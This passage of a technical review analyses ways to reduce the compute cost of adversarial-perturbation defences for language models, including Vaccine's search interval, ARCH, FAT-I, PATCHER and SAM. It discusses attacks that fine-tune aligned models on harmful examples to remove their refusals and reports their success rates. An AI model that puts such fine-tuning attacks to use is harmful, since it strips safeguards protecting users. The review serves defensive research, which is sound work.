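Such rare searches might also work because the steps between them may still be perturbed. Forward hooks stay attached to a layer until the program removes them. If the program left them in place after each search, the model would reuse the old perturbation until the next search, and a run with τ = 100 would perturb all 20,000 steps.

The pseudocode suggests that the steps between searches skip the perturbation rather than reuse the previous one. Its title mentions perturbing every τ steps, and its line for the steps in between uses the plain gradient. No line removes the hooks, but this is weak evidence of reuse, because the pseudocode for plain Vaccine also lacks such a line, and the README confirms that the program removes the hooks after the second pass in that case. The accompanying text fits either reading, since it says only that the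 algorithm no longer *searches* at every step. The README describes no interval option and gives no command for Accelerated Vaccine, so it doesn't settle how the program handled the hooks in these six runs.

The results make it unlikely that the program left every hook in place. If it had, each search would have added new shifts on top of the old ones, and every layer would have carried 200 of them by the end of the run with τ = 100. Even if the shifts pointed in unrelated directions, their combined length would have been about √200, or 14, times ρ. In the experiment with different budgets, raising ρ from 2 to 10 was enough to cut accuracy to 89.0%, yet τ = 100 produced the highest accuracy of all six runs.

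A program could also reuse the old shift between searches and replace it at each new search. This would be awkward, because a shift computed for one batch has a vector for every token position in every example, so it fits a later batch only if both have the same dimensions. Full Vaccine lowered accuracy by two points in this experiment, and training under stale shifts at every step would probably lower it too. The four accelerated runs instead averaged 94.65%, slightly above ordinary alignment. This is only weak evidence that they skipped the perturbation between searches, since the standard error on a difference between two runs is about 1.5 points.

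### Lasting effect or noise

If the program did skip the perturbation on most steps, the rare perturbed steps could plausibly still have a lasting effect. Huang and colleagues chose their settings so that the alignment loss would be close to zero by the end of training, when ordinary batches produce very small gradients. A perturbed batch may produce a much larger one. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient far larger than the recent ones causes an unusually large update. With AdamW's usual settings, one isolated large gradient can move a weight about 30 times as far as a normal step would, spread over the next few dozen steps.

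At τ = 100 the multiplier would be nearer 10, because the running average would still reflect the previous perturbed step. The 200 perturbed steps could then move the weights as far as 2,000 ordinary ones, so some real protection at τ = 100 is plausible. But at τ = 10,000 the one effective step would count for at most 30 ordinary steps out of 20,000, so the multiplier does not help explain a reduction of 6 points.

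The scores also get worse with each increase in the interval. If the four models from τ = 1 to τ = 10,000 were equally well protected, their scores would fall in that order by chance only 1 time in 24. This is mild evidence for a gradual decline in protection and against the claim that none is lost.

Reuse would not explain the result at τ = 10,000 either, because the model would spend thousands of steps under the same shift and could learn to cancel it. Noise is the most likely explanation for that row, since its score of 53.20 is only 2.0 points below the 55.20 that ordinary alignment achieved in the main experiment. For τ = 100, a real benefit that is smaller than the table suggests seems as likely as full protection. The two unperturbed or nearly unperturbed runs had similar scores, 59.20 and 58.80, but this may not mean that noise is small. If Huang and colleagues fixed the random seed,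 those runs would have been almost identical throughout, and their agreement would not show how much two independent runs differ.

### Later use of the interval

Searches of arXiv found no replication of the interval experiment and no later defence that uses the interval. The searches are a limited check, but the work that builds directly on Vaccine is consistent with their results.

Liu and colleagues still run two forward-backward pairs at every optimisation step. Their method has a setting for how often it recalculates which layers are likely to receive a shift, but it searches for the shift at every step. Akram and colleagues' method, VaccineBooster, combines Vaccine's shifts with a second defence called Booster, which simulates a harmful update to the weights. It needs about four forward-backward pairs per step and has no interval, although an interval would save more computation here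 than in plain Vaccine.

Akram and colleagues report a repeated run with identical settings and no fixed seed, which Huang and colleagues do not. After the same attack, one model refused 20% of the harmful prompts and the other refused 40%. With only ten test prompts, that is a difference of two answers, which is too little data to estimate how much the scores of Accelerated Vaccine would vary. It does show that two runs of the same method can easily look like different methods when the test is small.

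*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) still describe additional training overhead as a drawback of Vaccine. The survey adds that the size of the perturbation, ρ, needs careful tuning and that a poor choice can make the defence fail. Fewer perturbed steps might call for larger perturbations, so anyone who adopted an interval would probably have to tune it together with ρ, though the appendix doesn't test this.

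An interval τ also can't simply be copied from one training run to another. Akram and colleagues' alignment run takes 3,750 steps (three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 4), and Liu and colleagues' settings imply 4,000. If the step count starts at 0, τ = 1,000 would give 4 perturbed steps in either run instead of 20, and the first would fall at the beginning of any warm-up. The share of perturbed steps and their position in the learning-rate schedule are therefore more informative than τ.

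### The intervals between 1 and 100

Huang and colleagues tried no interval between 1 and 100, although nearly all of the time saving occurs in that range. At their measured speeds, τ = 10 would shorten the 83-minute alignment run to about 47 minutes, compared with 44 minutes at τ = 100, and the model would train on 2,000 perturbed steps instead of 200. τ = 10 should be at least as safe as τ = 100 if the protection at τ = 100 is real, and it leaves a much larger margin for error if that protection is partly noise. Testing intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 would also show how quickly protection falls off, which the published intervals are too far apart to show.

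## Storing perturbations and reusing them between updates

An algorithm can reuse the last perturbation between searches, whereas Accelerated Vaccine probably skips the perturbation on those steps. With reuse, the model trains under a perturbation at every step, though one computed for older weights. Adding a stored vector takes almost no computation, so the formula 1 + Kc/τ gives the same amount of computation for reuse as for skipping. However, reuse needs extra memory, and its value depends on how much an old perturbation still raises the loss.

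### Why an old perturbation does less

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings at the current weights, and g_old for the same gradient at the time of the search. The stored shift is δ_old = ε g_old / ‖g_old‖. By the straight-line approximation, adding it now raises the loss by about

g · δ_old = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and g_old. A fresh shift would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the effect that survives.

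In the earlier example, the gradient had length 5 and the budget was 0.5, so a fresh shift raised the loss by 2.5. If the old and new gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the stored shift still raises the loss by 2.25, but with a cosine of 0.3 the increase is only 0.75. Raising it by the full 2.5 at a cosine of 0.3 would take a budget of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and the straight-line approximation is less reliable for such a large shift. If the cosine falls below zero, the stored shift lowers the loss.

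Reusing a stored shift raises the loss more on average than skipping the shift between updates, even as the stored shift's effect fades. If the cosine falls evenly from 1 to 0.3 over an interval of ten steps, the stored shift raises the loss by about 1.6 per step on average. Skipping raises it by 2.5 at one step and by nothing at the other nine, which averages 0.25.

Apart from the general movement of the weights, the cosine also falls because each step under the stored shift adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that same shift, which tends to shrink g · δ_old. The model may therefore learn to withstand one direction and remain weak in others. Detecting this requires a fresh search, because the training loss includes only the stored shift.

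*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial perturbations to study a model rather than to defend it. Its training procedure keeps one set of perturbations for the whole run and improves it with three search steps on every batch. Its evaluation procedure computes new perturbations for each batch, with more steps, because the reused set could get stuck during training at a local optimum where it no longer tests anything.

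### A stored perturbation for every example

Since a shift doesn't fit text of a different length, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, store a separate shift for each training example and use it again when the same example comes up in a later epoch (a pass through the data). Their method works as follows:

1. In every T-th epoch, run a search with K inner steps for each example.
2. Average the new shift with the stored one, giving the old shift a weight of α and the new one a weight of 1 − α, and store the result.
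3. In all other epochs, look up the stored shift.
4. In every epoch, run the example with and without its shift, and change the weights to reduce both the ordinary loss and the difference between the two outputs.

The translation experiments used T = 15, K = 3 and α = 0.01. In a 150-epoch run, each example would get ten searches, and a stored perturbation could be up to 14 epochs old.

Zuo and colleagues compared ARCH mainly with SMART, which searches for a new perturbation at every training step. ARCH took about 70% less time to train a translation model and about 50% less to fine-tune BERT, where each search had only one or two inner steps. For a larger translation model, ARCH took 176 GPU-hours and SMART took 576. These savings are relative to SMART, not ordinary training. ARCH runs every example through the model twice even when it doesn't search.

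The saving also depends on how often training revisits each example, and there would be none if it saw each example only once. Vaccine's alignment run lasts 50 epochs, so searching for each example's perturbation only every tenth epoch would remove 90% of the search passes. Akram and colleagues' run lasts three epochs, so even a single search per example would leave a third of the search passes.

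The task scores did not get worse. In the table below, BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and is averaged over the six language directions in the smaller translation datasets. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and ANLI contains questions written to fool language models.

| Method | Shift | BLEU | GLUE | ANLI test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 33.25 | 81.5 | 48.4 |
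| R3F | Random noise | 34.03 | 83.7 | 48.8 |
| FreeLB | Fresh search | 33.87 | 83.3 | – |
| SMART | Fresh search | 34.17 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| ARCH | Stored | 34.58 | 84.5 | 49.2 |

ARCH has the best score in every column. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to steadier training. Because the model trains on the same perturbed example several times, the gradient norm varies less from step to step than with SMART or R3F.

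However, these results provide little evidence about how well stale shifts defend a model against attacks. Zuo and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary data, and they concede that stale shifts may not be strong attacks. Random noise, which needs no search, gains 2.2 points on GLUE, compared with 3.0 for ARCH. On ANLI, the only test of robustness, SMART beats ordinary training by only half a point, so it provided almost no protection that stale shifts could lose.

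The GLUE runs also used the oldest shifts. Zuo and colleagues computed them only once in ten epochs because the datasets were small. If they did this in the first epoch, as the pseudocode implies, the shifts came from a model that had barely begun to learn the task. Such shifts can still help the model generalise, but they would not reliably show the finished model's weaknesses.

Translation experiments give some evidence that the age of stored perturbations matters. On the German–English dataset, refreshing the perturbations every 5 epochs or computing them only once gave lower scores than refreshing them every 15 epochs. Zuo and colleagues suggest that refreshing every 5 epochs gave the model too little time to adapt to each perturbation, and that perturbations computed only once became outdated.

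The result for the moving average is harder to explain. Removing it lowered the score by about 0.3 BLEU points, while raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 made no difference. At α = 0.01, the old shift contributes only 1% of the stored one, so removing it should hardly matter. Differences between runs could account for the drop, or the code may have swapped the two weights.

### How much memory the stored perturbations need

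A shift takes up far more space than the text it belongs to. For an example of 256 tokens and a model with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, at 2 bytes per number, the size is

256 × 4,096 × 2 = 2,097,152 bytes, or about 2 MB

A stored perturbation takes about 2 MB per example, roughly 2,000 times more than the text itself, which takes 1 kB at 4 bytes per token. Storing one perturbation for each of the 2,000 examples in Vaccine's alignment data would take about 4 GB, which is manageable, but a million examples would take about 2 TB. Vaccine's shifts for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B would take 67 MB per example, or 134 GB for the alignment data.

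That is too much to keep in GPU memory, but it would fit on a disk. Each step would then need to read about 335 MB for a batch of five examples. At 3 GB per second, this would take 0.11 seconds, nearly a third of the 0.37 seconds an ordinary step takes on an A100. The program could avoid much of this delay by reading the next batch while the GPU works on the current one.

Zuo and colleagues had the same problem with a translation dataset of 4.5 million sentence pairs, for which they estimated that the shifts would take up about 100 GB. They therefore store shifts for only 10% of the examples. Before training, they average the word embeddings of each sentence into one vector and use these vectors to match each sentence without a stored shift to the most similar sentence that has one. During training, they average the matched sentence's shift over all its tokens, because the two sentences may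 differ in length, and add the resulting vector to every token of the sentence without a stored shift.

In translation, scores were about the same with 10% of the shifts as with all of them, and were still good with 1%, or 1,400 examples. When Zuo and colleagues picked the neighbour at random instead, scores fell and varied much more between runs, so the borrowed shifts carry some information about the sentence.

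Averaging could weaken the defence, because an adversarial shift pushes each token in its own direction, and vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If the shifts for a sentence's m tokens are all equally long and at right angles to one another, the averaged vector raises the loss by only 1/m as much as the original shift, even on the sentence it came from. For 25 tokens, that is 4%. Real shifts probably have some direction in common, so averaging should weaken them less, but Zuo and colleagues did not measure how much.

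Other designs use less memory. ReFAT, a defence for chat models, stores a direction shared by all prompts instead of a separate shift for each one. A method that only needs a good starting point for the next search can store just the sign of each number, which takes one bit instead of 16 and reduces the 2 MB example to 131 kB.

### How quickly an example's perturbation changes

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measured how stable perturbations are and then tested whether reusing them reduces robustness. They call their method FAT. They worked with BERT classifiers and compared perturbations by the share of components with the same sign, which would be about 50% for two unrelated perturbations.

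They first compared perturbations from one-step and multi-step searches on 1,000 film reviews and found that the signs agreed in more than 90% of the components. They concluded that extra inner steps are redundant for language models, so FAT uses only one.

They also compared each review's shift with its shift from the previous epoch, and found that 77% to 97% of the signs agreed. If all components had the same magnitude, the cosines would be 0.54 and 0.94. Small components change sign most easily, so the true cosines are probably higher. This suggests that a one-epoch-old shift would keep more than half of its effect, and usually much more.

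Two features of the measurement may make shifts look more stable than they are. First, FAT starts each search from a small random shift with the same signs as the stored one, so the new shift inherits some of the old signs. With the published settings and normally distributed gradient components, I estimate that shifts from two unrelated gradients would agree on roughly 55% of signs, about five percentage points above chance. Second, the reviews came from the test set, so the model never trained on their shifts and had no chance to learn to resist those directions.

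The interval version, FAT-I, uses this stability to save computation. In every I-th epoch it computes and stores a new shift for each example, and in the other epochs it adds the stored one. If a search pass takes as much computation as a training pass, FAT-I with one inner step requires an average of 1 + 1/I ordinary steps of computation per update, while FAT requires 2. FAT-I's training time is therefore (I + 1)/(2I) of FAT's, or 75% for I = 2 and 67% for I = 3. Yang and colleagues derived these figures from the number of backward passes and did not time the runs.

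Three programs attacked 800 test examples from each dataset. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and TextBugger also changes characters. The last three columns give the percentage of examples that the model still classified correctly under attack.

| Dataset | I | Estimated time | Accuracy without attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 100% | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 75.0 |
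| IMDB | 2 | 75% | 95.0 | 68.8 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| IMDB | 3 | 67% | 94.8 | 64.0 | 43.1 | 68.1 |
| AGNEWS | 1 | 100% | 95.1 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 63.6 |
| AGNEWS | 2 | 75% | 95.3 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| AGNEWS | 3 | 67% | 95.2 | 60.1 | 47.8 | 63.3 |
| QNLI | 1 | 100% | 91.1 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 44.3 |
| QNLI | 2 | 75% | 91.5 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
| QNLI | 3 | 67% | 91.4 | 45.8 | 32.5 | 40.9 |

The standard error of a difference between two of these attack results is about 2.4 points. On AGNEWS (news articles) and QNLI (pairs of a question and a sentence), every loss from reuse is small enough to be chance. That is not true on IMDB (film reviews), where accuracy under BERT-Attack falls by 5.1 points at I = 2 and by 12.0 points, or about five standard errors, at I = 3. Yang and colleagues' summary, that a longer interval saves time "without much decay" in robustness, fits AGNEWS and QNLI but not IMDB.

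Overfitting to repeated perturbations is a better explanation than general movement of the weights for why IMDB suffers most. IMDB has 25,000 training examples, while each of the other datasets has more than 100,000. With equal batch sizes, the model therefore takes the fewest steps between refreshes on IMDB, so its stored perturbations should be the least outdated. Even with a new search in every epoch, robustness on IMDB declined slightly after 30 epochs, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations had become too similar.

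Reuse compares more favourably when search effort is equal. FAT-3 searches ten times for each example in a 30-epoch run, as many times as FAT does in ten epochs. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025), the published version of the work, gives results for the ten-epoch FAT run, which kept 37.8% accuracy on IMDB, 37.1% on AGNEWS and 29.1% on QNLI under TextFooler. FAT-3 kept 64.0%, 60.1% and 45.8%, respectively. The 20 extra epochs with stored shifts came with large accuracy gains but doubled the total computation.

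It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the stored shifts, because Yang and colleagues did not test a version that skips the perturbation in those 20 epochs. Longer training alone might have helped. Reusing shifts takes more memory than skipping the perturbation, and the program has to manage the stored shifts, but without this control the FAT-I results can't show that reuse protects better.

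The published version keeps both findings about similarity but leaves out FAT-I. Its measured training times show that storing and reusing perturbations makes FAT slightly slower than the same method with random starting points. Its results also support using a single inner step. After 30 epochs, five-step training was slightly more robust than one-step training from random starts but had taken three times as long. One-step training from stored signs did slightly better than both. Yang and colleagues did not test large language models, partly because of the expense.

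### Reusing an attack on the weights

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reuses perturbations to defend against harmful fine-tuning, with a method called PATCHER that perturbs the model's weights instead of its embeddings. A weight perturbation works for any batch, whatever its length, so the program needs to store only one at a time. The memory required therefore depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of data.

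PATCHER alternates between an attack and a defence:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Go back to the original weights and train on safe answers for k steps. At each step, average the loss of the current model with its loss after adding δ to the weights.
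4. Repeat from item 1 with the new weights.

The main experiments use 15 rounds of k = 1,000 defence steps, or 15,000 in total. Each defence step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps because it runs the model both with and without δ. The attacks add 300 steps per 1,000 defence steps, so the total computation should be about 2.3 times that of ordinary alignment. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the defence took 2.25 hours and ordinary alignment took 1 hour. Running a new 300-step attack before every defence step would raise the total to about 302 times that of ordinary alignment, more than 130 times as much as with reuse. TAR, an older defence that computes new attacks for each update, took 2.5 hours in the same comparison and completed only 250 updates, each with 64 attack steps.

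Two propositions support this design. Both concern the gap between the gradient PATCHER trains on and the ideal gradient, which would account exactly for how a real attacker's fine-tuning changes the model.

Proposition 1 bounds the error when the simulated attack has fewer steps than the real one, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of missing steps. This is why PATCHER simulates 300 steps instead of a few. The proof assumes that both attacks use the same data and learning rate, which a defender can't ensure. When the real attacker used five times the learning rate, the average attack success rate against PATCHER rose to 64.4%.

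Proposition 2 concerns reuse. Keeping the same attack vector for k defence steps adds at most about

η² M₋ M₊ T k

to the relative error, where η is the learning rate, T is the number of attack steps, and M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change as the weights move. The learning rate appears squared because two small effects multiply. The weights move only a little in k steps, and an attack that starts from slightly different weights ends up with only a slightly different vector.

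This doesn't settle how long reuse is safe. The error limit is about η M₋ T with a fresh attack vector, and reuse multiplies it by roughly 1 + η M₊ k. With a learning rate η of 0.00001 and k = 1,000, reuse raises the limit by about 1% if M₊ is 1 and doubles it if M₊ is 100, but the paper gives no value for M₊. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use AdamW, which rescales every step.

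After alignment, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts. It also gives the estimated compute, 2 + 300/k in units of an ordinary step, assuming the same number of defence steps in each run.

| Reuse of each attack vector | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | Average (%) | Estimated cost |
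|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| 500 steps | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary alignment | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 | 51.1 | 1 |

Raising k from 200 to 500 steps changes the average by one point and improves one of the three scores. Raising it from 500 to 1,000 worsens all three scores and increases the average by nearly half, while estimated compute falls by only 12%. So k = 500 looks like the better choice, although the main experiments use 1,000. Even at k = 1,000, PATCHER keeps about four-fifths of the reduction it achieves at k = 200.

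The paper doesn't report whether the three runs had the same number of defence steps or the same number of rounds, and the answer could change this reading. If each run had 15 rounds, the run at k = 200 would have had only 3,000 defence steps, and the differences in the table would reflect both staleness and training length.

PATCHER also provides direct evidence that a model can adapt too closely to a stored shift. When the defence loss gave much more than half its weight to the attacked model, the loss with δ added fell well below the loss without it, and training became unstable. With all the weight on the attacked model, it could produce incoherent answers. Giving half the weight to the unshifted model prevented this.

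With that safeguard, the protection carries over to new attacks. Each round begins with a fresh simulated attack on new random batches, and these attacks raised the loss on safe answers more slowly as the rounds went on. The model was therefore learning more than how to cancel one vector. FAT-I and ARCH have no comparable test of a stored shift against a fresh one during training.

Storing δ raised peak memory from 35 GB to 44 GB for this 1.5-billion-parameter model. A parallel version runs the attack and the defence at the same time on separate GPUs, so the defence has to work with an attacked model from an earlier round. This cut the time from 2.25 to 1.55 hours but raised total memory to 91 GB. With one GPU for each process, it would take 3.1 GPU-hours, more than the original version.

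With the parallel version, attack success rose from 18.2% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 18.1% to 26.1% on BeaverTails. The paper describes the loss of protection as marginal, which is true on AdvBench, but the BeaverTails increase is well beyond the spread between runs with different random seeds. The parallel version also used longer simulated attacks, so staleness may not be the only cause of that increase.

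## Perturbing only part of the training run or part of the data

A fixed interval is only one way to search less often. A training program can also start perturbing late in the run, stop early, pick steps at random, lengthen the search as training goes on, or perturb only some of the examples in each batch. The computation depends only on the total amount of searching, so the cost formula becomes

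C = 1 + c K̄

where K̄ is the average number of inner steps per training step. (With a fixed interval, K̄ = K/τ, which gives the earlier formula.) Protection may also depend on when the searching happens.

### Three placements of 1,000 perturbed steps

A 10,000-step run that applies perturbation in 1,000 steps, with K = 1 and c = 1, has K̄ = 0.1 and C = 1.1. It therefore takes as much computation as 11,000 ordinary steps, regardless of which 1,000 steps use perturbation.

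The learning rate partly determines how much the model can learn from those steps. The middle columns of the table show the sum of the learning rates over the perturbed steps, counting a step at the peak rate as 1. The schedule with warm-up has the same shape as Vaccine's.

| Placement | Constant rate | Cosine decay | Warm-up, then cosine decay | Ordinary steps after the last perturbed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
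| Spread evenly | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 9 or fewer |
| First 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 992 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Last 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Under plain cosine decay, the last 1,000 steps can move the weights less than a hundredth as far as the first 1,000, so perturbing embeddings only at the end of training should have very little effect.

Models can forget their protection during later ordinary training, which favours putting the perturbed steps last instead of first. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary training halves the protection every 1,000 steps. A model perturbed only at the start then keeps 1/512 of its protection after 9,000 ordinary steps. If the perturbed steps are evenly spaced, the model loses about 0.6% of its protection between one perturbed step and the next, and if they come last, it loses none.

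Spacing the perturbed steps evenly avoids both problems. A late block of perturbed steps could still do better, but only if the learning rate stays high enough for the model to adapt. Moving the block to the middle of the run doesn't help much. Under plain cosine decay, the learning rates for steps 5,000 to 6,000 add up to the equivalent of 422 steps at the peak rate, but the 4,000 ordinary steps that follow would leave only a sixteenth of the protection.

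The halving rate is only illustrative. Forgetting may be slow during alignment, because the ordinary steps train the same safe answers as the perturbed ones. But a defence against harmful fine-tuning also has to last through the customer's training, which in Vaccine's experiments was about 4,000 unperturbed steps. If protection fades during ordinary alignment, it will probably fade during the customer's training too.

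Perturbing each step at random with probability p = 0.1 takes almost the same compute as even spacing, since the number of perturbed steps in a 10,000-step run averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. Random selection also keeps the perturbed steps from lining up with the order of the data. Vaccine's alignment data fills 400 batches per epoch, which is a multiple of 100. If a program kept the data in the same order every epoch, perturbing every 100th step (τ = 100) would perturb the same four batches, or 20 examples, each time. When p is very small, however, random selection may leave a run with no perturbed steps. With p = 1/10,000, the chance of this is 14% in a run of 20,000 steps.

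### Late starts in image classifiers

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, asked whether the early searches for perturbations in adversarial training are useful. They trained a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, on adversarial images throughout, then tested the finished model on adversarial images computed from its weights at earlier epochs. The model classified images from the first epochs almost as well as unaltered ones, so the perturbations found early in training had little effect on the final model.

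Delayed adversarial training uses ordinary images until the training loss levels off, then runs a ten-step search for adversarial perturbations on every batch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut a WideResNet's training time from 14.7 to 7.8 hours and raised its accuracy under attack from 48.5% to 49.7%. Accuracy under attack rose by 3.4 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.1 points on a ResNet-50, and didn't change for two networks on the harder CIFAR-100.

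Ordinary training took 2.2 hours, so the published times imply that the switch came at around epoch 86 of 155 and that, even with the delay, about 45% of the run was still perturbed. When Gupta and colleagues switched after the learning rate had dropped, accuracy suffered on both ordinary and adversarial images. They concluded that one can't simply train a model to convergence and make it robust afterwards.

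Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, recommend starting adversarial training between epochs 110 and 140 of a 200-epoch run, and warn that starting only at the very end usually gives low robustness. Their learning rate falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, so they start after the first drop, which Gupta and colleagues advise against.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained on ordinary images for the first 180 of 200 epochs and on adversarial images for the last 20. The error rate under attack dropped sharply after the switch and matched that of a model trained adversarially throughout, while the error on ordinary images rose slightly. These results, averaged over five runs, would mean that nine-tenths of the overhead is avoidable.

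The learning rate in the last epochs might explain the conflict, since a model can adapt late in training only if its weights can still change. The number of perturbed examples in the late phase also matters, and the same fraction of a run can contain very different numbers of them. Twenty epochs on 50,000 images give a million, whereas the last tenth of Vaccine's alignment run contains 10,000.

A method can also start perturbing late and use a shorter search for each perturbation. *FROD* (2023), a defence for object detectors, trains first on ordinary images, then on adversarial images from a one-step search.

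### Lengthening the search over time

Instead of skipping the early searches, a program can make them shorter. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, raise the number of inner steps in a straight line over the run:

K_t = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T

where t is the current epoch and T the total. As K_t grows, each inner step gets smaller, so the search can always travel the same total distance. Early searches are short and coarse, and later ones are long and fine. The reasoning is that a network still learning basic features doesn't need accurate adversarial examples, while later in training the loss changes more steeply with the input and a coarse search misses the worst shifts.

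On CIFAR-10 they compared this with searches of fixed length:

| Inner steps | Time (s) | Multiple of ordinary training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 1 | 94.75 | 0.0 |
| 2 throughout | 6,913 | 3.3 | 90.16 | 31.70 |
| 2 rising to 10 | 14,309 | 6.8 | 85.52 | 47.62 |
| 10 throughout | 23,108 | 11.0 | 85.27 | 47.31 |

The times closely match the training-time formula. With c = 1, training with ten inner steps should take 11 times as long as ordinary training, and increasing the number of steps from 2 to 10 during the run, for an average of about 6, should take 7 times as long. The increasing schedule did not reduce robustness, but using two inner steps throughout the run reduced it by about 16 points.

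This table has no run with six inner steps throughout, which would take about as much computation as the rising schedule. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits comes closer to that comparison. A schedule rising from 5 to 40 steps, averaging about 22, gave 91.5% accuracy under attack in 698 seconds. A fixed 20 steps gave 85.2% in 567 seconds, and a fixed 40 gave 90.6% in 1,086 seconds. The rising schedule took 23% longer than the fixed 20 steps and was over six points more accurate. That suggests inner steps help more late in training, but the rising schedule also included much longer searches. A schedule that fell from 40 to 5 steps would take the same amount of computation and would show whether the order matters.

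Vaccine would not benefit from this method because its search has only one inner step. For a ten-step search like that of Xhonneux and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 2 to 10 over the run would reduce the compute from 11 to about 7 times that of ordinary training. Using all ten steps, but only in the last tenth of the run, would reduce it to twice that of ordinary training.

### Evidence from perturbing weights

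Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the weights during training instead of the input. It finds the shift by the same rule as a one-step embedding search, but uses the gradient for the weights. Like Vaccine, it needs two forward-backward pairs per step. SAM is designed to find a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, because models at flat minima tend to be more accurate on new data.

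Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022) tested applying SAM only at fixed intervals, with ordinary training in between, in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. The first two models in the table are vision transformers (ViT) trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the others are convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last two columns give the share of full SAM's accuracy gain that was retained.

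| Model | Ordinary (%) | SAM every 5th step (%) | SAM every 10th step (%) | SAM every step (%) | Gain kept, every 5th | Gain kept, every 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 20% | 8% |
| ViT-B-32 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 27% | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 83% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 58% | 47% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 78% | 59% |

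The transformers lost most of the benefit at an interval of 5, whereas Vaccine appeared to keep 93% of it at an interval of 100. The convolutional networks kept more than half of the benefit at an interval of 5 and 37% to 44% at an interval of 20.

LookSAM restored the transformers' accuracy by reusing part of the last SAM gradient between searches. It splits the SAM gradient into a component along the ordinary gradient and one at right angles to it. The second component changes slowly, so LookSAM stores it and adds it to the ordinary gradient until the next search. With a search every 5 steps, ViT-B-16 reached 79.8% accuracy, the same as with full SAM. An epoch took 70.5 seconds, compared with 103.1 for full SAM and 59.7 for ordinary training.

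SAM kept far more of its benefit when concentrated at the end of the run than when spread evenly across it. Zhou and colleagues found that using SAM for only the last one to five epochs of a 200-epoch run, at most 2.5% of training, gave a WideResNet about the same test error as using it throughout. When SAM came first and ordinary training followed, a substantial gap remained even if SAM covered 80% of the run. A rough comparison with the even-spacing results, which come from other networks, ranks late SAM first, evenly spread SAM second and early SAM last.

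Their explanation starts from the idea that training can settle only in minima that its own noise doesn't throw it out of. For SAM, they prove that such a minimum must satisfy

‖H‖² (1 + ρ²γ‖H‖²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose size measures sharpness; ρ is the size of the weight shift; η is the learning rate; B is the batch size; and γ describes the gradient noise. Without the bracket, the same limit applies to ordinary training, which tends to end up close to it. When training switches to SAM, the bracket raises the left side above the limit. The weights then leave the minimum exponentially fast and settle in a flatter part of the same valley.

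The learning rate is squared in this limit, so a tenfold cut makes the limit 100 times looser. If the cut comes before the switch, the old minimum may also satisfy SAM's condition, in which case the theory no longer predicts an escape. This agrees with the concern about perturbing only late in a decaying schedule. The proof relies on simplifications, including a squared loss and a constant perturbation size, and it doesn't cover adversarial training.

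*Effective Gradient Sample Size via Variation Estimation for Accelerating Sharpness aware Minimization* (2024) adjusts the rate of SAM steps as needed during training. It criticises LookSAM's fixed interval for ignoring how the importance of sharpness changes over the run.

### What does not carry over to embeddings

The SAM results concern accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to attack. A few late epochs of SAM can give a model all of the method's extra accuracy without giving it enough adversarial training to withstand an attack. Zhou and colleagues' test of late adversarial training is closer to embedding perturbation because they perturbed the input and measured error under attack.

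Embedding shifts are also specific to particular examples, unlike weight shifts. Applying them in fifty late steps with batches of five would perturb at most 250 examples, and the SAM theory does not imply that the protection would extend to the rest.

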